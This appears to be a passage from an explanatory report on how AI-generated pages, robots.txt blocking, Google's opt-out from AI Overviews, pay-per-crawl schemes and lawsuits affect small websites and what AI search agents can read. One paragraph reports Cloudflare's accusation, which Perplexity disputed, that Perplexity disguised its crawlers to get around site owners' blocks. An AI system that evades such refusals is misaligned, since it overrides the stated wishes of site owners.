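Machine-written pages can be accurate. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. It found evidence that the web's content was becoming less varied in meaning, but no statistically significant evidence that it was becoming less accurate. These findings don't prove that accuracy held up, but they fit the pattern in the simulation by Yu and colleagues.

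Small publishers use AI too. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many links they had from well-linked sites. AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most-linked group. They also cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that detected AI use in about 9% of articles, mostly at small local outlets.

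A search company that removed every page with AI text would therefore remove a larger share of pages from small sites than from large ones. Some of those pages are first-hand sources. If a dog-walking business uses AI to write a page about its own prices, the page is still the best evidence of what it charges. He and Govindan's site-level method might do less harm, because in tests it flagged fewer than 1% of sites where AI had only polished human writing. They also found that few personal and organisational sites were mostly machine-written.

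The simulations also assume a pace of change that nobody has observed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share of the web has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. In Druck and Smith's data, the AI-generated share of ChatGPT's citations rose by nearly 4 points in five months, or about 9 points a year. At either rate, a typical set of ten pages would gain about one machine-written page a year. The simulations replaced one page with a machine-written one every round and added no new human-written pages.

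Even that comparison overstates how close the real web is to the simulated loop, because new pages on the real web come from many models and many different prompts. The collapse in Druck and Smith's simulation came from pages that repeated the model's own answer to the same question. Druck and Smith could not tell how many of the pages that ChatGPT already cites repeat its answers in this way.

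## Blocking, opt-outs and payment

A page can be online, accurate and up to date but still unavailable to an agent because its owner has told AI companies not to read it. Owners usually do this in robots.txt, a text file that lists what crawlers may fetch. An orchid grower could add two lines that name Perplexity's crawler and ask it to fetch nothing. Those lines would not affect ChatGPT, whose crawlers have other names, and Perplexity could ignore them because compliance is voluntary.

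### Which news sites block AI systems

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) follows 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025. It uses ratings of accuracy and political slant from Media Bias/Fact Check, old copies of each site's robots.txt file from web archives, and estimates of monthly visits from Semrush, a company that sells traffic data. It counts a site as blocking an AI system if the site refuses the crawler that builds the system's search index or the one that makes live fetches. With one exception, it ignores crawlers that collect training data, because a site can refuse training and still let an agent read its pages.

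By the end of 2025, 3,224 of the sites (40%) had blocked at least one of the five systems studied. Of these, 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 had blocked Grok. For Gemini, the count is 412, or 2,871 if it includes sites that used Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that covers both training and Gemini's live answers.

Sites with high factual ratings made up 54.5% of the sample but 85% to 97% of the sites that blocked, depending on the AI system. Newspapers made up 26% of the sample and 47% to 96% of the sites that blocked. The smallest fifth of sites made up at most 8% of those that blocked. The data don't show why small sites rarely block. Some owners may want referrals from AI systems, and others may never have edited their robots.txt file.

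To see how this changed what AI systems could read, Zhou and colleagues averaged the ratings of the sites that had not blocked each system. They weighted each site by its 2022 search traffic, so that the averages would change only when a site blocked or unblocked a system. The sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average and shifted to the political right. Those open to Gemini changed little on either measure.

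### Where AI systems send news readers

Visits AI systems sent to these sites were more concentrated than visits from ordinary search. In 2025, the HHI, which has a maximum of 10,000, was 57 for ordinary search, 166 for Grok and 475 for Perplexity, with the other three systems in between. Those values are what you would get if visits were split equally among about 175, 60 and 21 sites. Shi and colleagues found the reverse for ChatGPT's referrals to websites of every kind, so the pattern may be specific to news and media.

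Small news sites had little traffic to lose from this. The largest fifth of the sites received about 95% of the visits from every channel, including ordinary search, leaving about 5% for the other 6,500 or so. The difference in concentration is therefore mostly between large sites and very large ones.

AI systems also sent people to more reliable sites. On a factual scale from 0 to 10, where lower is better, the average was 2.50 for ordinary search and between 1.68 and 2.18 for the AI systems. This is partly because they sent people to different types of site. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of AI referrals and 1.7% of search referrals, while newspapers received 6% to 13% of AI referrals and 23.6% of search referrals. People may bring more research questions to a chatbot and look for the day's news on Google. If so, the better ratings are weak evidence of how well each system chooses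 among sites for the same question.

Blocking doesn't seem to explain why Perplexity's referrals are so concentrated. Their HHI rose from about 260 when the data began to about 590 at the end of 2025, while the sites still open to Perplexity became only slightly more concentrated. The pages Perplexity chooses, or the questions its users ask and the links they click, must account for most of the rise.

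### What blocking costs a site

Zhou and colleagues could estimate the effect of a block only for Perplexity, which had the longest run of data and many sites that blocked it at different times. They compared sites that blocked it with sites that had not yet blocked it or never did. Visits from Perplexity followed similar trends in both groups before the block, then fell by 46% to 48% at the blocking sites, depending on the statistical method. The fall was 54% to 59% when the analysis also accounted for blocks by similar sites. These percentages are approximate because the researchers added one visit to every monthly total before taking logarithms, which matters when many totals are at or near zero.

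A site that refuses Perplexity's crawlers could still keep about half its visits from Perplexity, possibly because Perplexity links to pages it has learned about from another company's index or doesn't always obey robots.txt. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed.

All chatbots together supplied less than 1% of page views on the sites that Chartbeat measured in late 2025, so the owner of a typical site would hardly notice losing half of the visits from Perplexity.

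Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, estimate a much larger loss. Their main sample was 30 big publishers, including CNN and the New York Times, about three-quarters of which blocked at least one AI crawler. They studied the period before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and measured total visits, from any source, in the six weeks after a block. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates:

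| Traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | −7.1% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −14% to +1% |
| Comscore household panel | −6.3% | −14% to +2% |

The Comscore figures are the most relevant to a site that depends on human readers, because they exclude bots. But they are also consistent with no loss, and another statistical method put the fall at only about 2%. The three sources agree, but they all cover the same few publishers over the same weeks, so an unrelated drop in news reading would show up in each of them.

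Zhao and Berman offer two explanations. AI systems may mention a publisher less often after it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting it directly, or the publisher may lose clicks on links in AI answers. They consider the first more likely because AI systems sent very few visits before May 2024.

Neither explanation fits a fall within six weeks very well. The version of ChatGPT most people used at that time answered from training data that OpenAI had already collected, and a new line in robots.txt could not remove a newspaper from a finished model. Zhao and Berman ruled out some alternatives. Traffic was not already falling before the blocks, randomly chosen dates produced no similar effect, and most of the publishers changed nothing else in the file at the time. Over a longer period, the estimates stayed negative, but after about 20 weeks they could not be distinguished from zero.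 With so few publishers, the result does not prove that blocking drives readers away, but it gives a large site reason to test a block before relying on it.

Smaller publishers showed no sign of a loss. The estimate for news sites ranked 101st to 500th was a 1.7% rise, with a margin of error from a 9% fall to a 14% rise. That range is too wide to rule out the loss found among the largest sites, and even the 500th news site is far bigger than the orchid grower's.

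### Who gains when a site blocks

If one newspaper blocks Perplexity, some of its readers presumably end up at another site. Zhou and colleagues looked for these readers by asking whether a site's visits from Perplexity rose as more sites of similar size blocked it. The following figures, calculated from their estimates, show the change when sites with 10% of a group's traffic block:

| Size of site | Change in visits from Perplexity |
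|---|---|
| Largest fifth | +101% |
| Second fifth | +38% |
| Middle fifth | +13% |
| Fourth fifth | +1% |
| Smallest fifth | −14% |

(With another method, the smallest sites gained 9%.) Visits to a site also rose, but by much less, when other sites with similar factual ratings blocked. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the displaced visits go mostly to the largest sites that remain open, so small publishers gain little from a rival's block.

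The first figure in the table is too big to be an effect of displaced readers alone. Suppose the blockers had 10% of the group's Perplexity visits and lost 47% of them, which is 4.7% of the group's visits. If the remaining sites got all of these, their total would rise by about 5%. Even if the blockers had lost every visit, the total would rise by only 11%, which is far from doubling.

A more likely explanation is that Perplexity was growing during these years, and its growth reached large sites first. Large sites also blocked the most, so the two trends coincide. The effect vanished when the researchers checked their result by randomly shuffling sizes and ratings among the sites. But shuffling would also remove any link between size and growth, so this check can't distinguish the two explanations.

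The conclusion may still be right. The largest fifth of sites receive 95% of visits, so displaced readers would mostly go to large sites even if Perplexity distributed them in proportion to existing traffic.

### The British order and Google's opt-out

Until 2026, a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by hiding its snippets from ordinary results or by leaving Google Search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) changed this on June 3, 2026, with an order, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). According to the CMA's summary, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI, explain clearly how it uses that content, and attribute it properly. The CMA expects the order to help publishers negotiate deals with Google, which is different from requiring Google to pay.

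Google began testing an opt-out the same day, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and made it available worldwide in August. The owner changes one setting in Search Console. Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, says that the site's text and links disappear from AI Overviews and AI Mode, usually within a day or two, and that its position in ordinary results does not suffer. An owner can also apply the setting to one part of a site, so the grower could withhold the plant-care guides and leave the shop pages in. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that control over individual pages would take Google nine months, which would mean about March 2027 if that period began with the order.

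The setting doesn't cover training or the Gemini app, as 9to5Google points out, and the page stays in Google's ordinary index. A search agent that uses ordinary results could therefore still find a page that AI Mode isn't allowed to use. An owner who wants to keep a page from all AI systems also has to block each company's crawlers.

Opting out may make news sites less visible in Google search. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that as Google introduced the opt-out setting, it was also putting Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. Wilson-Beales cites a report that a site that opts out could lose its place there, though Google has not confirmed this.

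A second British order, dated June 17 and described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, and to be open about how it does so. That could help owners like those who lost most of their traffic after ranking updates and never learned why, but it doesn't entitle them to their old positions.

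Google's opt-out is free, and a small site can use it as easily as a newspaper can. Opting out brings no payment, so the owner needs to know how many visits it could affect.

### One site that opted out for a month

In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) describes trying the opt-out setting on his own site, which publishes advice on search marketing. Links to the site had been appearing in Google's AI features 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of all its appearances in Google. These appearances practically stopped within an hour of the change. When he opted back in after 28 days, they returned almost as quickly.

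Google did not yet report clicks from AI features separately, so Shepard compared the site's total clicks with and without them. He estimated that people clicked on 0.9% of the links shown in AI features, compared with about 0.4% of the site's appearances overall. On that basis, AI features supplied 21% of the site's clicks from Google. His range for the click rate, 0.7% to 1.1%, would put that share between about 16% and 26%.

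He also found that the site's ordinary listings got 2.3% more clicks when it appeared in AI features, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. That raised his total to 23%. But his figures imply only about 650 ordinary clicks in 28 days, so the extra 2.3% is about 15 clicks, which could easily be normal monthly variation.

The 21% also comes from only five to nine clicks a day on one site, with no comparison site. A change in rankings or public interest during those four weeks would distort it. Shepard warns against applying the result elsewhere and notes that he had worked to get the site cited by AI systems. In one of his examples, a single AI answer linked to the site three times. The site's click rate is about nine per 1,000 links shown, whereas Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies about three for an average cited site.

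The test measures what one site loses by opting out of AI Overviews, not what websites lose because of overviews. Agarwal and Sen, by contrast, removed the whole overview from the page. When a site opts out, the overview still appears, but Google writes it using other sites. Google's help page warns owners that this content "may appear similar to yours".

If the grower's page ranks first for 1,000 searches for advice on repotting orchids, the experiment suggests it would get about 120 clicks on its ordinary result with an overview above it, plus perhaps three from a link inside the overview. If the grower alone opted out, the page would lose only those three clicks. If the overview disappeared, the page would get about 230. Every grower would therefore do better if enough of them opted out to make the overview impossible to write, but each one does slightly better by staying in.

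Site owners can now check the first part of this calculation. On November 2, Google still had nothing to announce about more AI data (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). In December, it announced reports on clicks from its AI features (Loew, 2026, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*). These reports group searches by topic and withhold their exact wording, which Google says protects privacy (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Wilson-Beales points out that a site puts these clicks at risk by opting out but would not lose them all, because some of the same readers would arrive through ordinary results.

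### Offers to pay for pages

Cloudflare can enforce a site owner's refusal to admit AI crawlers because visits to its customers' sites pass through its network. In July 2025, it began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly joined sites, unless the owner chose to admit them. It also started a private test of Pay per Crawl, in which a crawler that requests a page receives a price and must agree to pay before it can read the page.

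Cloudflare includes blocking in its free plan, so even the smallest site can use it. Income from paid crawling is much less certain. At $10 per thousand views, each human visit earns the orchid grower one cent in advertising, so a crawler would have to pay a cent per page to match it. Brave charges half a cent per search. An agent that ran one search and opened two such pages would spend 2.5 cents, five times the cost of the search alone. Its owner might tell it to skip any page with a price. If AI systems did pay for 500 pages a month, the grower would earn $5.

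Google uses the same main crawler for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, so a site that charged that crawler for access would risk disappearing from ordinary search results too.

Large publishers have sold licences directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a five-year agreement between OpenAI and News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million. For a grower with a few hundred pages, the legal work alone would probably cost more than a licence would earn.

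Two schemes from 2025 could in principle bring money to smaller sites. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to share with publishers whose work its assistant and browser used. A site responsible for a millionth of that use would get $42.50. Really Simple Licensing, a standard backed by Reddit, Yahoo and others, lets any site state its price in robots.txt and join a collective that negotiates for its members, similar to the collective bargaining Peyronnet proposed. Joining is free, but a stated price brings in money only if AI companies accept it.

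### Lawsuits and European proceedings

The main lawsuits come from companies that can afford years in court. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in October 2024. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Small sites could benefit from a precedent without paying for it, but suing on their own is rarely practical. In the United States, owners generally can't claim fixed damages or legal fees unless they registered the work promptly with the Copyright Office, which few people do for a hobby page.

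The largest known payout is a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors, worth about $3,000 a book, which a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers pirated books that the company downloaded. Websites get nothing from it because it does not cover web pages that the company's systems read to answer a question.

A court victory for the big publishers could even leave small sites worse off. If AI companies needed permission for every page, they might sign licences with a few hundred publishers and stop reading other sites, because asking millions of owners would cost too much. A rule that let AI companies read any page whose owner had not refused would keep small sites available to them, but would not require them to pay the owners.

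In Europe, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission in mid-2025 that AI Overviews were reducing publishers' traffic and income. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse*, the alliance argued that most publishers could not opt out of AI Overviews without leaving Google Search. In December 2025, the Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Google's opt-out addresses the complaint about refusal, but not the one about lost income. A small site can benefit from such a case without hiring a lawyer, but any fine would go to public funds, and an owner who wanted compensation would usually have to sue separately.

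### What is left for agents to read

Blocking affects agents most when the sites that block them are more reliable than the sites that stay open. Suppose ten pages answer a question. Six are right 90% of the time and four are right 60% of the time, so a page picked at random is right 78% of the time. If three of the more reliable pages refuse AI crawlers, the figure falls to 73%. An agent that can recognise good sites will still find a page that is right 90% of the time, but it will have only two equally reliable pages to check it against.

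Perplexity seems to have compensated in this way so far. As good sites blocked it, the average rating of the news sites it sent people to got only slightly worse and stayed better than the average for ordinary search. But Perplexity's average covers thousands of sites, so it would hardly change if the only local paper covering a town's planning disputes blocked AI agents. An agent asked about one of those disputes would then have no comparable source.

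Sites that exist to be cited are the least likely to block AI agents. A company that publishes machine-written product comparisons wants AI systems to repeat them, so it will leave its pages open even if AI companies pay nothing. If two of ten pages are machine-written and four of the other eight block agents, the machine-written share of what an agent can read rises from 20% to 33%.

Whether a site benefits from blocking agents depends on how it earns money. A nursery that sells plants wants agents to read its prices and opening hours. A magazine with paying subscribers has good reason to block them, because it may lose sales if an agent gives its articles away. Agents' visits earn the advertising-funded grower nothing and add a little to the hosting bill, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhao and Berman found that blocking brought readers back. Blocking would mostly deny agents the page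 without helping its owner, unless enough other sites also blocked them to force a payment.

Some of the conflict is avoidable. The grower can refuse training crawlers and admit those that fetch pages live, which at least leaves a chance of a citation and a visit. The grower can also open only part of the site, so that an agent can read a warning about a toxic pesticide but not ten years of growing records. An agent's developer can have it tell users when a relevant site has refused access, because they will otherwise assume that it has read the best pages available.

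Payment for each read would give the grower a reason to keep the site open, but only if developers want to buy the page. A developer who tests an agent only on whether its answers are correct may see no gain from a second independent source. The grower's page is valuable when the first source is wrong, so a developer would have to test such cases before deciding how much the page is worth.
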